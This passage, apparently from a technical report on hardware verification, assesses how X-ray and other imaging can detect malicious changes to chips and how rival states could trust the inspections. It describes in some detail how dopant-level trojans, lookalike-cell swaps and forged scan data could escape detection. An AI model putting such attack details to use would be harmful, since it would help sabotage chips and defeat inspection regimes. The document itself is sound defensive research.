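The software must first flatten each layer of the chip in the volume. A tilt of only 0.1° raises one side of a region 40 micrometres wide by 70 nm. The lowest wiring layers are a few tens of nanometres thick, so a level slice through the tilted volume could start among the wires of one layer and end among the vias above it. A wire would then seem to break off halfway. Holler and colleagues avoided this in *Chip Scan* by cutting the volume at a height that changes in steps from one area to the next.

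When an area is too large for one scan, the software joins several together. In *Comparing Circuit Connectivity Between All-Metal GDS Layouts*, Harris, Larson and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories examined the errors this causes, as part of IARPA's RAVEN programme. Designers usually make the contact points between wires and vias larger than necessary, so a layer can shift slightly without appearing to break a connection. But if the software compares the chip in small patches, the same shift can push a wire over the edge of a patch, and the software reports a break. Harris and colleagues therefore aligned each layer of each patch with the design separately.

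X-rays have an advantage at this step because one scan records all the layers in their true positions. Laboratories that grind a chip away have to stretch the image of each layer to fit the next.

### Separating metal from insulator

The next step, segmentation, labels each voxel as metal or insulator. The simplest method labels every voxel above a chosen density threshold as metal. If the threshold is too low, wires look too wide and neighbouring ones merge, creating connections that do not exist on the chip (shorts). If it is too high, thin wires break up and real connections are lost (opens).

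X-ray studies usually measure segmentation errors per voxel. Kang and colleagues, for example, used the bit-error rate, and *Advantage of Machine Learning over Maximum Likelihood in Limited-Angle Low-Photon X-Ray Tomography* (2021) uses a similar measure for circuits made of silicon and copper.

A voxel error rate is a poor guide to how many connections are wrong. Suppose that metal and insulator differ in density by *d*, that random noise has a standard deviation *σ*, and that the threshold lies halfway between the two densities. The share of wrong labels is then

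Q(*d*/2*σ*),

where Q(*x*) is the share of a bell curve more than *x* standard deviations above its mean. An error rate of one in a million requires *d* to be about 9.5 times *σ*.

A via that fills 27 voxels needs much less contrast, because the software can average them. If the noise is independent between voxels, averaging reduces it by a factor of √27, or 5.2. A contrast of 1.8*σ* is then enough to decide whether the via is there with an error rate of one in a million, even though labelling its voxels individually would get 18% of them wrong. This calculation assumes that the via's expected position is known, and another advantage of a layout file is that it provides this position.

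Electron-microscope researchers have started counting connection errors instead. In *SAMSEM*, Gehrmann, Ricker and colleagues (2026) adapted Meta's Segment Anything Model 2, a general-purpose image model, to find metal wires in electron-microscope images of chips. They counted opens, shorts, invented wires and missed wires. Their model labelled 97.2% of pixels correctly, and U-Net, a widely used neural network, labelled 96.6% correctly. On the same 36,413 wires, their model made 263 connection errors and U-Net made 1,618.

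The model takes images 1,024 pixels wide, but microscope images are often at least 10,000 pixels wide. When the researchers used only a version that shrank whole images to fit, the images became so coarse that neighbouring wires merged, and the number of shorts rose from 146 to 1,519. An X-ray scan too coarse for the wire pitch would probably fail in the same way.

Cutting the images into small patches preserved the detail, but it sometimes caused the model to mark metal that wasn't there in patches that were almost all background. The researchers now run both versions and use a simple program to choose the better result for each patch. If both results look unreliable, the program flags the patch for a person to inspect.

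### Tracing wires and vias

The software then separates the layers and follows each piece of metal through the vias to the layers above and below. Metal that is electrically joined forms one net. If one net connects five terminals and another connects eight, a false via where their wires cross merges them into one net with 13 terminals. A missed via splits a net in two.

Designers often connect the same two wires with neighbouring vias for reliability. If the software merges these vias, the netlist is still correct, but merging vias from different nets introduces a false short. To judge how serious the merged vias in the NIST team's image were, an inspector would need to know which nets they belonged to.

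Gehrmann and colleagues left vias out of their study because existing methods already detect them reliably. That is reasonable for electron-microscope images of an exposed layer, but it doesn't necessarily apply to a flat X-ray scan, because the missing cones blur the ends of vias.

Standard design software is also poorly suited to counting the resulting errors. It normally compares two circuits using their transistors as reference points, but a layout recovered from an image may contain only metal. It also counts a short across many parallel wires as one error, however many connections it affects. Harris and colleagues wrote a program that follows each wire from the edge of a patch and records where it leaves again. It treats an extra exit as a short and a missing exit as an open. With this method, one break in a four-way junction counted as four lost connections.

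Their program found a short and an open close together that the commercial software missed, but it reported a false difference when a wire forked at the edge of the patch. The commercial software handled that case correctly. They recommend using both programs.

### Recognising cells and writing the netlist

Chips contain many copies of the same standard cells, so software can recognise a cell by comparing its image with a library of known ones. If the inspector has no library, the software can build one from patterns that repeat across the chip. James says images of small areas are enough to obtain most of a chip's cell library. Alternatively, the software can identify individual transistors, trace their connections and work out which logical function they perform.

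The typical error is to confuse two similar cells. NAND and NOR cells can each have two inputs and one output, but a NAND cell outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1, whereas a NOR cell outputs 1 only when both are 0. If the software labels one as the other, the netlist will describe a circuit that computes something else, even if every wire is correct.

Such cells may be distinguishable even in an X-ray image that doesn't show the transistors' fins. In a study of electron-microscope images discussed below, researchers distinguished similar cells partly by the positions of their vias, which are metal and much easier to see with X-rays than the fins. Holler and colleagues also suggest detecting the trace elements in each transistor from the X-rays they emit when irradiated. This would help the software tell n-type from p-type transistors, but Holler and colleagues have not demonstrated it on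 a chip.

The netlist then records each cell and the net attached to each of its terminals, which makes some earlier mistakes obvious. If the outputs of two ordinary logic cells share a net, the software has probably added a false short, and an input with no connection suggests a false open. Karadağ and colleagues propose correcting some errors in the netlist rather than in the images, because this may take less work. An inspector looking for tampering should check the image before correcting anything, since the odd connection may really be on the chip.

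### X-ray images compared with a layout file

The published X-ray comparisons have covered only very small parts of chips. In their 2019 study of a "16 nm" chip, Holler and colleagues compared slices through an inverter with the same slices of its layout. An inverter turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, and the simplest kind has two transistors. The comparison shows that the scan can reproduce a real cell, but it gives little evidence of how often the software would make a mistake across millions of cells.

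*Chip Scan* went further and automatically converted part of the Metal 1 layer into separate wires. All the connections matched the layout file. The researchers then replaced a small piece of wiring in the file with a fake pattern, and software found the mismatch with the scan. According to the paper, the software could also detect missing wiring. This test is stronger evidence than the remark in *The Naked Chip* that the flaw was immediately obvious, because the software didn't rely on a person who knew where to look. But *Chip Scan* doesn't report how many changes were tested or how many false alarms there were.

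The finely scanned region was 40 micrometres across and covered about one eighty-thousandth of a square centimetre. The NIST team compared 100 square micrometres of its "130 nm" chip, or one millionth of a square centimetre, with the layout file. *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging* notes that its authors knew of no other structure-by-structure check of this kind. The largest patch that Harris and colleagues tested measured 30 by 78 micrometres, had 22 layers, and came from an edited design file rather than a scan.

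No published X-ray study seems to give an error rate per wire, via or cell. The best available figures come from electron microscopes.

### Error rates with electron microscopes

Gehrmann and colleagues used images of 48 metal layers from 14 chips, with structures from about 200 nm down to 20 nm. They trained their model on seven of the chips and tested it on new images of the same seven. It made 0.72 errors per 100 wires, and more than half of them were shorts. On the other seven chips, it made 5.53 errors per 100 wires, mostly opens. When trained on images of all 14 chips, it made 0.62 errors per 100 wires.

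These rates probably overstate the model's own errors. One test image accounted for 92 of the 263 errors on the familiar chips because its reference drawing was slightly misaligned with the photograph. The people who made the reference drawings partly by hand sometimes could not tell whether two wires touched. Grinding had also removed some wires and vias from the unfamiliar chips. An X-ray scan would avoid this damage, and a layout file would be a better reference than a hand-corrected drawing.

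The eightfold difference between familiar and unfamiliar chips suggests that inspectors should train their software on other chips from the same manufacturing process. Inspectors should be able to do this for a verification chip if the states involved agree on that process in advance.

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, is the most direct test of using a layout file to find alterations. The team had four chips of their own design and the layout file for each. They could not alter the finished chips, so a "red team" changed the files. For each chip, it made four changes that imitated an added logic cell and six that imitated a replaced one. A "blue team" then had to find the differences without knowing where they were.

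The blue team removed the silicon from the back of each chip and photographed the lowest layer, which contains the cells. The photographs were difficult to align with the layout because stitching them together had distorted the combined image into a slight trapezoid. To find added cells, the software looked for vias where the layout showed only filler cells, which fill empty space and have no logical function. To find replaced cells, it compared each cell with a reference image of the same cell type.

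| Chip | Cells | Changes found | False alarms | False alarms per million cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "90 nm" | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 300 |
| "65 nm" | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 11 |
| "40 nm" | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 16 |
| "28 nm" | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 245 |

The software found all 16 added cells but missed three of the 24 replacements, and all three misses were on the "28 nm" chip. It found all 30 changes on the three older chips, but a sample that small is still compatible with a true miss rate of almost 10%. The method also did not check the wiring above the cells, so it could not have found a change made only there.

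The oldest chip had the highest false-alarm rate even though its features were the largest, which suggests that image quality mattered as much as feature size. Debris or dust affected 161 cells. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that one speck or hair can hide a whole row of cells on the "28 nm" chip. The university also says that the team examined just over 1.5 million cells, less than half the total in the table, perhaps because that figure leaves out filler cells. Using the lower count would more than double the false-alarm rate.

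Photographing the 0.96 square millimetres of the "28 nm" chip took about 36 hours, and the software took another four. At the rate of the 2019 flat scan, an X-ray instrument would take about five years to cover the same area, although it would record every layer and leave the wiring in place.

Neither study helps much to predict error rates on the newest chips. Karadağ and colleagues found only four papers on reverse engineering chips with FinFETs and none on chips with gate-all-around transistors. They also tried to reproduce the main results of 30 published tools and datasets, and succeeded for only seven.

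### A billion vias

Even a very low error rate produces many false differences on a large chip. If a die has a billion vias and the software misjudges one in a million, the inspector will have

10⁹ × 10⁻⁶ = 1,000

false differences to examine. If someone has altered one via and the software finds it, the list has 1,001 entries, and any one of them has only about a 0.1% chance of being the real change.

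The measured rates would produce far longer lists. At the rate for the "28 nm" chip, a die with a billion cells would give 245,000 false alarms. Checking them at one a minute would take about 4,100 hours, or two working years. At Gehrmann and colleagues' best rate, a billion wires would contain more than six million errors.

After the image is checked, some places will need another scan. On the 2019 instrument, scanning a region 10 micrometres across at 18.9 nm resolution would take almost four hours, if scan time is proportional to area. Rescanning 1,000 such regions would take about five months.

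If all the errors came from random noise, a longer first scan would work better. Reducing the error rate from one in a million to one in a billion requires raising the contrast from 9.5 to 12 times the noise. Noise falls with the square root of the exposure, so the scan needs only about 60% more exposure. A billion vias would then produce about one false difference.

Many errors have causes that a longer exposure does not fix, such as a badly joined scan or the missing cones. Repeating the scan at the same tilt could repeat the error. A second scan at a different tilt would be more informative because it would blur the vias differently.

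A small chip is much easier to check. If it has five million vias and the error rate is one in a million, an inspector would have about five false differences to examine. Puschner and colleagues' test of a "65 nm" chip produced only six false alarms, which a person could check in an afternoon.

### Separating normal variation from a change

Manufactured wires have rough edges and rounded corners, so comparing every voxel with the sharp rectangles in the layout file would flag almost every wire. Holler and colleagues note that wires can differ considerably from their drawn shapes as long as the connections stay the same. Comparing connections instead of outlines therefore avoids flagging most harmless differences.

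Harris and colleagues made a hole in a wire without breaking any connection. Their most sensitive method, which models the electrical resistance of every piece of metal, reported 22,725 differences. When the software first simplified the circuit, it reported none. Splitting one via in two, which also left the connections unchanged, produced 461 differences before simplification and 13 afterwards. Simplification can also hide deliberate changes that leave the connections intact, such as a thinner wire, so an inspector may want to run the sensitive method on the most important parts of the chip.

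Metal fill needs a different rule because the original layout file may not contain it. In the "130 nm" chip that the NIST team scanned, the fill squares formed a regular grid, spaced 1.3 micrometres apart and at least 0.9 micrometres from any wiring. Software could identify this pattern, ignore squares that fit it and touch nothing, and report any that are out of place or connected to a wire.

The best way to judge normal variation in a cell is to compare it with other copies on the same die. A rounded corner that appears in every copy probably comes from the manufacturing process, but an inspector should look at a via that is in a different place in only one copy among thousands. Puschner and colleagues searched for replaced cells in roughly this way, though the method works less well for cell types that appear only a few times.

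*EVHA* (Al Hasan, Mostafiz and colleagues, 2022) proposes designing the reference cells into the chip. Designers would put extra copies of every type of cell into unused space and connect them so that a machine could test their logic completely within seconds. Copies that passed would serve as references for the rest of the die. Since they came from the same factory run, they would have much the same normal variation as the cells under inspection.

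The researchers planned to test this on electron-microscope images of "28 nm" chips containing hidden alterations, and aimed to scan a 4 by 4 mm chip in less than a day. The reference cells must be in the design before manufacturing, so the method would suit a new verification chip but could not help with one already in use.

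## Malicious changes that an X-ray image can miss

Levi and Aeppli claim that no hardware trojan (a malicious change to a chip's circuit) can hide from X-ray laminography. Their evidence, including the test with an altered design file, concerns only the wiring. The claim is reasonable for changes to a chip's metal, much weaker for changes to the chemistry of the silicon, and wrong for stored data and for flaws in the agreed design.

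### Changes to the metal

Most ways of altering a circuit change its metal. An added logic cell needs vias and wires to connect it to the rest of the chip, a rerouted signal leaves a wire in the wrong place, and a missing via leaves a gap. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) lists metal, gate lines and the outlines of the transistors' silicon among the features an electron microscope reliably shows. An X-ray image that resolves the lowest wires should also show changes to the metal, if the scan covers the right place and the software reads it correctly.

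An attacker who expects this kind of inspection has good reason to leave the wiring alone and change the transistors instead.

### Changes to the dopants

Pure silicon conducts poorly, so manufacturers add small amounts of other elements, called dopants. Boron makes silicon p-type, and phosphorus or arsenic makes it n-type. The arrangement of these two types determines how a transistor behaves.

Becker and colleagues proposed a trojan that changes only the dopants. Their simplest example is an inverter that always outputs 1 because parts of its transistors have the wrong type of dopant. All the metal, gate lines and silicon outlines still match the layout file. In the extended version of the paper, *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (2014), Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues point out that some commercial chips already use a very similar technique to hide their circuits from competitors,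 so the change can be manufactured.

X-ray phase contrast depends mainly on electron density, which dopants hardly affect. Suppose that one silicon atom in 500 gives way to a dopant, which is fairly heavy doping. Arsenic has 33 electrons, silicon 14 and boron 5, so exchanging arsenic for boron changes the electron density by

(33 − 5) / (500 × 14) = 0.4%.

The difference between copper and silicon dioxide is about 600 times larger. If the required exposure grows with the inverse square of the contrast, showing the exchange as clearly as a copper wire of the same thickness would take about 360,000 times the exposure. Exchanging phosphorus for boron would be even harder to see, because phosphorus has only 15 electrons.

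In some recent processes, manufacturers make the p-type parts of transistors from a mixture of silicon and germanium, which is noticeably denser than silicon. Replacing one of these parts with n-type silicon might show up in a very sharp image, but changing only the part's dopants would not.

Altering a few transistors can seriously weaken a chip's security. Becker and colleagues applied their method to a design derived from the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. An attacker trying to guess one of its 128-bit numbers would normally face 2¹²⁸ possibilities, but the alteration lets the attacker reduce this to a much smaller number of their choosing. With 2³² possibilities (about 4.3 billion), which a computer can easily try, the output still passed a standard set of statistical tests for randomness, and the circuit passed its built-in self-test. If a verification chip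 made its secret keys this way, someone who knew of the change could work out the keys and forge the chip's reports.

In a second example, the researchers changed the power consumption of just two gates in an encryption circuit. The circuit still computed correctly, but anyone who measured its power use in the right way could recover the secret key. Tests that check only a chip's outputs cannot find a change like this. Both examples come from academic research, and Becker and colleagues noted in 2013 that nobody had yet found a hardware trojan in a real product.

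### Ways to see dopants

An electron microscope can reveal dopant changes. In *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) tested a chip that used the same principle to hide its circuit. They removed everything above the contacts, the lowest metal connections to the silicon, and imaged the chip with an electron microscope. The electron beam charges each contact differently depending on the type of silicon beneath it, so the contacts differ in brightness. From the images, the researchers could distinguish all four combinations of dopant and surrounding silicon that they needed to tell apart.

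This method destroys the chip, so it is suitable only for testing a sample of chips. It also needs up to 16 times as many images as photographing a metal layer.

X-ray fluorescence, which Holler and colleagues suggested for telling n-type from p-type transistors, may eventually offer a non-destructive alternative. It identifies elements by the energies of the photons they emit, so a detector can pick out a few dopant atoms among many silicon atoms. *Non-destructive X-ray imaging of patterned delta-layer devices in silicon* (D’Anna, Ferreira Sanchez and colleagues, 2022) describes using it to map arsenic in a simple device at a resolution of about 1 micrometre. The device's electrical properties at low temperature were unchanged after an exposure of 2,000 photons per square nanometre, similar to the exposure in Deng and colleagues' chip scan. But the device, a strip of doped silicon with metal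 contacts, had no radiation-sensitive gate oxide.

Masteghin, Gervais and colleagues used a much narrower beam, about 15 nm wide, in *Detection Sensitivity Limit of Hundreds of Atoms with X-Ray Fluorescence Microscopy* (2023). They estimate that a one-second exposure could find an isolated group of 3,000 gallium atoms in silicon. They detected as few as 650 atoms within the beam by adding up the signal along regularly spaced lines. At the doping level assumed above, a cube of silicon 30 nm wide contains about 2,700 dopant atoms, so the sensitivity is close to what checking a small transistor requires. Scanning time is a bigger problem, because a square centimetre would take about 14,000 years at one second per point and one point every 15 nm.

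The method also works badly for boron, whose characteristic photons have so little energy that the chip absorbs nearly all of them. An inspector might notice that arsenic was missing from a transistor but be unable to tell whether boron had replaced it.

Other non-destructive methods are even further from inspecting a processor. In *Non-destructive 3D doping imaging of silicon sensors* (2026), Xie, Bergamaschi and colleagues mapped the doping of working X-ray sensors in three dimensions, but at a resolution of tens of micrometres. *Element-specific, non-destructive profiling of layered heterostructures* (2024) reports depth profiles of single arsenic layers with sub-nanometre precision, but in specially made samples with flat layers.

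### Invisible inversions

Dopant changes require tampering with the manufacturing process. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) studied an attack that one person with access to the layout file could carry out. The attacker replaces a standard cell with another from the same library that looks almost the same but performs a different function. The factory then makes the chip as usual.

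Most of the closest lookalikes among logic cells perform opposite functions. For example, a buffer passes its input unchanged, whereas an inverter reverses it. An XOR cell outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and an XNOR cell outputs 1 when they match. Dorschel and colleagues call such pairs "invisible inversions" when the two cells are indistinguishable in images.

They looked for these pairs in Puschner and colleagues' electron-microscope images of four chips, taken from behind. They combined images of 50 copies of each type of cell to find the true positions of its vias, because single images contain dust and noise. They then compared every pair of cells that had the same width but different functions. The similarity score is the share of vias that match, so 1 means that all of them match.

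| Chip | Pairs with a score of 1 | Copies of the cells in those pairs | Average score of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "90 nm" | 1 | 8,298 | 0.35 |
| "65 nm" | 0 | – | 0.37 |
| "40 nm" | 1 | 31 | 0.37 |
| "28 nm" | 5 | 9,631 | 0.50 |

The five pairs on the "28 nm" chip involve nine types of cell, which make up less than 1% of its cells. Even the "65 nm" chip had a pair with a score of 0.97, and the researchers' software missed about half of the simulated swaps between some of that chip's most similar cells.

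Working only with design files, the researchers disabled the check that keeps ordinary programs out of protected memory in a small processor. They needed only two swaps in a "28 nm" version and three in a "65 nm" version, and did not have to move any wires. The change was always active, so a test program that tried to read protected memory would have exposed it. A trojan that waits for a rare trigger would be harder to find by testing but would need more swaps.

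Dorschel and colleagues doubt that better electron-microscope images of the same kind would distinguish the lookalike cells, because the cells have the same via pattern. They considered grinding down to the lowest metal layer from the front, which could distinguish some lookalikes, such as an inverter and a NOR cell on the "40 nm" chip. But they expect little or no difference in that layer between the XOR and XNOR cells on the "90 nm" chip. Dopant-sensitive imaging could help with some pairs, though they expect it to be costly and difficult across a whole die.

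The paper mentions X-ray tomography only briefly, as a method that could in theory check every chip but currently needs a synchrotron or lacks resolution, and does not test it. Two ordinary cells with different functions must differ somewhere in how their transistors are connected, so a sufficiently sharp three-dimensional image might distinguish them even if their vias match. X-rays should show a difference in the lowest wires well, but how well they show one in the gate lines depends on the gate material. Older processes such as 90 nm generally use silicon gates, which have the same weak contrast with silicon dioxide as the fins do. A small experiment that scans a known pair of lookalike cells would settle the question for one cell library.

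Defending against these changes is much easier than detecting them, because designers can tell their software not to use the lookalike cells. An attacker who inserted one would then have to replace a cell that looks different, which an inspector could see. Excluding all nine types from the "28 nm" test processor increased its area by 0.013% and its power consumption by 0.022%. Analysing that library, which designers need to do only once, took about a day of computing on a laptop and a few hours of a person's time.

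For the remaining cells, the new method found all 24 replaced cells in Puschner and colleagues' test, including the three they had missed. It also reduced false alarms on the "28 nm" chip from 343 to 91, but bright spots in the "65 nm" images caused more than 5,000 false alarms.

Dorschel and colleagues expect lookalikes to become more common as processes shrink, which gives states commissioning a verification chip another reason to choose an older process. But they should also check the specific library, because the "90 nm" library had an identical pair and the "65 nm" library had none.

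### Stored contents

Two chips can have the same structure and run different software. Flash memory stores a bit as charge on a conductor called a floating gate. A gate 100 nm wide and 50 nm thick already contains about 350 million electrons, so even a thousand more would make no visible difference to its density. *Direct charge measurement in Floating Gate transistors of Flash EEPROM* describes a way to detect the stored charge with an electron microscope, but this requires access to the transistors. Ordinary working memory is even harder to inspect because its contents disappear when the power goes off.

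Some of the fuses that manufacturers use to store keys and settings permanently work by melting or displacing a piece of conductor, which can leave a visible gap. Others work by breaking through an insulator only a few nanometres thick, and current X-ray scans would probably miss the break.

The problem is greatest for a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuit the user loads after manufacture. Krachenfels, Seifert and Tajik (2021), in *Trojan Awakener*, explain that pictures of an FPGA's layout can't reveal a trojan in the loaded circuit because the layout is the same whatever circuit is loaded.

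Inspectors can read a chip's memory electrically and compare it with the agreed contents. They should do this before an X-ray scan, since the radiation may erase flash memory. The circuit that reports the contents could report them falsely, so inspectors also have to check that circuit's structure. For a new verification chip, it would be safer to keep the essential software in read-only memory that stores each bit as the presence or absence of a via. Inspectors could then use an X-ray scan to check the software along with the wiring.

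### Flaws in the agreed design

Comparing an X-ray image of a chip with the agreed design won't reveal a backdoor that is already in the design, because the two will match. Dorschel and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the finished design is clean. Becker and colleagues list several ways a flaw could enter the design before it is finished, including through a malicious employee, a hacker or a block of circuitry bought from another company. They cite a design for a processor trojan that gives an attacker complete control when a particular network message arrives.

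Engineers look for such flaws in the design files using functional tests or formal verification, a mathematical proof that a circuit behaves as specified. These methods cannot find a change the factory makes later.

### Seeing the state of the transistors with a laser

Laser logic state imaging can show some of what X-rays miss, because it detects whether a transistor is switched on or off. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so the inspector can scan an infrared laser across the transistors from the back of the chip. The inspector stops the chip's clock and varies the supply voltage slightly, about 80,000 times a second. This changes the number of free electrons and holes in the transistors, which changes how much light they reflect. Transistors that are on respond differently from those that are off. The technique can reveal a trojan even before it is triggered.

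Krachenfels and colleagues tested the method on two "28 nm" FPGAs and one "20 nm" FPGA. They compared images taken before and after changing the loaded circuit, and report detecting changes as small as a single configuration bit. On one of the "28 nm" chips they also found two standard test trojans, one of which added just six logic gates.

The method leaves the chip working but makes several demands on it:

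- The laser needs a clear path to the back of the die. Many chips already sit face down in their packages, so the inspector may only have to remove a lid.
- The inspector must be able to stop the clock at the same step each time, since a different step would put many transistors in a different state.
- The supply voltage must be adjustable. The researchers had to remove the larger capacitors that keep it steady from the circuit board, and suggest adding switches to disconnect them.
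- An inspector checking an FPGA needs a reference image of a copy with the correct circuit loaded.

The laser spot was about 1 micrometre wide, much larger than a transistor. The scan could still reveal small changes because it moved in much finer steps and the inspector looked only for differences. A special lens can improve the resolution to 250 nm. With one measurement every 250 nm and 2.1 milliseconds per measurement, the shortest time used in the experiments, scanning a square centimetre would take about 39 days.

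For a chip with a fixed circuit, Krachenfels and colleagues think an inspector could compare the image with the layout file instead of a reference chip. They also expect the laser scan to detect dopant trojans, since doping affects how silicon reflects the laser, but they had no such chip to test. The laser scan can miss a change made only in the metal, which X-rays show best. An inspector using both should do the laser scan first, because it needs a running chip and the chip may not run after the X-ray scan.

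Simpler electrical tests are also worth doing, such as running the chip through many inputs and comparing its power consumption with that of a trusted copy. Becker and colleagues estimate that these comparisons usually miss trojans smaller than about 0.01% to 0.1% of the circuit, so a few altered transistors in a large processor would probably go undetected.

Laser imaging will not work on chips with power wiring on the back, such as those made on Intel's 18A process, because the metal blocks the light. *Determining Optimal FIB Access Points using DFT-guided Simulation Data* (2026) describes electron-beam probing as a replacement, but engineers have to cut holes through the front wiring to reach the parts they want to measure. Thermal imaging doesn't require holes. In *Effective Fault Isolation Beyond 2nm Programmable Logic by Dynamic ELITE* (2025), engineers located a fault in a "2 nm" chip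 from the heat its transistors gave off during a test. But thermal imaging is a poor substitute for laser imaging because an inactive trojan gives off very little heat. States that want to inspect a verification chip with a laser should choose a process that leaves the back of the die free of metal.

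## Trusting the imaging facility when rival states inspect each other's chips

An X-ray scan can settle a dispute about a chip only if both states believe the result. The state that supplied the chip wants it to pass, and might swap the chip, doctor the data or hand over a misleading design. It also fears that the inspectors might copy its design, sabotage the chip during the scan or invent a fault.

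### What each side could falsify

| Step | What the inspected state could do | What the inspecting state could do |
|---|---|---|
| Handing over the chip | Supply a clean copy in place of an altered one | Swap in an altered copy to support a false accusation |
| Moving the chip under the beam | Skip the altered area and scan a clean copy of the same block instead | Hold the beam on one spot to change or destroy transistors |
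| Recording the raw data | Replace measured diffraction patterns with calculated ones | Add patterns that show a fault |
| Reconstructing the image | Use software that fills in the expected circuit | Use software that introduces a difference |
| Comparing it with the design | Supply a layout file that already contains the backdoor | Keep a copy of the layout file |
| Returning the chip | Blame the scan for a fault that was already there | Return a different or altered chip |

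Tampering during the scan is the easiest problem to deal with. Anceau and colleagues changed individual transistors with a narrow X-ray beam, so whoever runs the instrument could do the same during a scan. But a high-resolution scan will probably ruin an ordinary chip anyway. If the states agree that no scanned chip goes into service, sabotaging one gains nothing. They can lock the scanned chips in a joint store and re-examine them if a dispute arises.

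A radiation-hardened chip might survive a coarse scan and go into service. The raw data would then give the inspected state some protection against excess exposure, because each diffraction pattern shows roughly how many photons crossed the scanned spot. The state would also need its own X-ray counter in the beam, in case the operators leave the beam on while the detector is not recording.

### Custody of the chip

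Once the inspectors have chosen a chip, neither side should be alone with it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes similar rules for the factories that make guarantee processors. Each bloc would keep at least one person on site, cameras would run continuously, and chips would travel between facilities in tamper-evident packaging. An international body would also assign chips to testing facilities at random, so that a cheater could not direct an altered chip to a friendly laboratory.

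Seals are the weakest part of this arrangement. In *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, a study of the equipment nuclear inspectors use, Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024) assume that a state left alone with the equipment can defeat most seals, locks and passwords without leaving a trace. People from both sides therefore have to watch the chip as well. They could do so for the week it takes to scan a 2 mm chip at 50 nm resolution, but hardly for a scan that takes years.

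*Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) also recommends building a physical unclonable function into the chip. This is a circuit that turns tiny manufacturing differences between transistors into a number unique to that chip. Inspectors could record a public key based on this number when they choose the chip, and check it again at the instrument. A substitute would fail the check unless someone had extracted the secret number from the original chip. Researchers have done this with an electron microscope for at least one design.

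This check is less reliable after the scan. X-rays shift the voltages at which transistors switch, and many of these circuits depend on small differences in those voltages. The chip might therefore give a different number even though nobody has swapped it.

Inspectors could instead identify a chip by its wiring, since the exact roughness of the copper wires' edges should differ between two copies of the same chip. They could scan a small region in a few hours and compare it with an earlier scan of the same place. Nobody seems to have tested how reliably this would distinguish two chips from the same wafer.

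### Raw data and reconstruction

The two states can split the detector's output into identical streams before any shared computer handles it, and each can store its own copy. After the scan at each angle, their computers exchange cryptographic hashes of their copies. A hash is a short number that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the data, so neither side can later edit its copy without the other noticing.

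A few hard drives could hold the data from a small chip. The one-minute scans at the Advanced Photon Source used 1,200 exposures for each area of 20 by 20 micrometres. A chip 2 mm square contains 10,000 such areas, which gives 12 million exposures, or about 55 terabytes at two bytes per pixel. Storing two copies of the 110 petabytes from a fine scan of a square centimetre would be much harder.

Matching copies do not prove that the detector recorded the real chip. Calculating a diffraction pattern from a layout file takes little more than a Fourier transform, and software can add realistic noise. To hide one via in a scan like that of the "16 nm" chip, a forger would have to consistently change at least two patterns at each of 2,872 angles, which a program could do automatically.

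Vavrek and colleagues developed a test for this kind of tampering in radiation detectors. Before handing over a detector, the inspectors run it through a secret, random series of settings, such as different voltages and measuring times, and record the output. When they get it back, they repeat the series. Radioactive decay is random, so even an honest detector never gives exactly the same result twice. For each pair of measurements, the inspectors therefore calculate

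*R* = (1/*J*) Σ (*p*ⱼ − *p*′ⱼ)² / (*p*ⱼ + *p*′ⱼ),

where *p*ⱼ and *p*′ⱼ are the counts in energy channel *j* before and after, and *J* is the number of channels. If the differences are only random, *R* is close to 1. A much larger value suggests tampering.

The test detected both kinds of tampering the researchers tried. In one attack, malicious code duplicated a random 10% of the detected gamma rays, only when an inspection was due, so a warhead missing a tenth of its material would have looked complete. The code replaced functions in a widely used software library, so checking the analysis program itself for changes would not have revealed the attack.

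Inspectors could test an X-ray instrument in the same way, using a sample whose structure only they know. But malicious code might act only when the inspected chip is in the beam. A challenge during the scan would be harder to evade. For example, the inspectors could, without warning, slide a thin film with randomly scattered gold particles into the beam. The particles would change the diffraction pattern in a way a forger could not calculate in advance. This method is untested for chip inspection, and the film would have to stay out of the beam for most of the scan to avoid spoiling the image.

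Marks on the die, like the NIST team's tungsten ones, would help check the stage. If inspectors place them at random, every part of the image has to contain the right marks, so an operator could not pass off one block of memory as another. Software could also search the image for two areas with identical wire roughness, which would suggest someone had used the same data twice.

Each side should then reconstruct the image on its own computers, preferably with independently written software. If the raw data are the same and the images differ, the software or its settings must be the cause. The two sides can rescan a disputed via within hours. If they still disagree, they can cut into the chip at that point and examine it together under an electron microscope. Full delayering, unlike X-ray imaging, would have destroyed this evidence before the dispute arose.

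### Test chips with planted changes

Both states also need to know how often the inspection misses a change. Each could add test chips containing changes that only it knows about, along with some unaltered chips to check for false alarms. Puschner and colleagues altered only the layout files in their blind test. Rival states could have a factory make a few chips from altered designs, which would test the scan as well as the software.

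If an inspection misses a fraction *m* of changes, the chance that it finds all of *n* planted ones is

(1 − *m*)ⁿ.

An inspection that misses 1% of changes (*m* = 1%) has about a 5% chance of finding all of 300 planted changes (*n* = 300). The states would therefore have to plant about 300 changes, and the inspection would have to find every one, before they could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 100. One chip could contain all 300, but the operators would soon recognise it as a test.

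Planted changes are good at exposing weak software and careless work, but less effective against a dishonest operator who reports every planted change and hides one particular trojan. Giving both sides the raw data is better protection against this.

### A neutral facility or two instruments

Roughly 50 synchrotrons operate in some 20 countries, but most lack an instrument that can image a chip's finest wiring. Published high-resolution images of chips come mainly from Switzerland, the United States and Germany. Synchrotrons of the new, brighter type that began with MAX IV operate in Sweden, France, Brazil, the United States, Switzerland, Japan and China.

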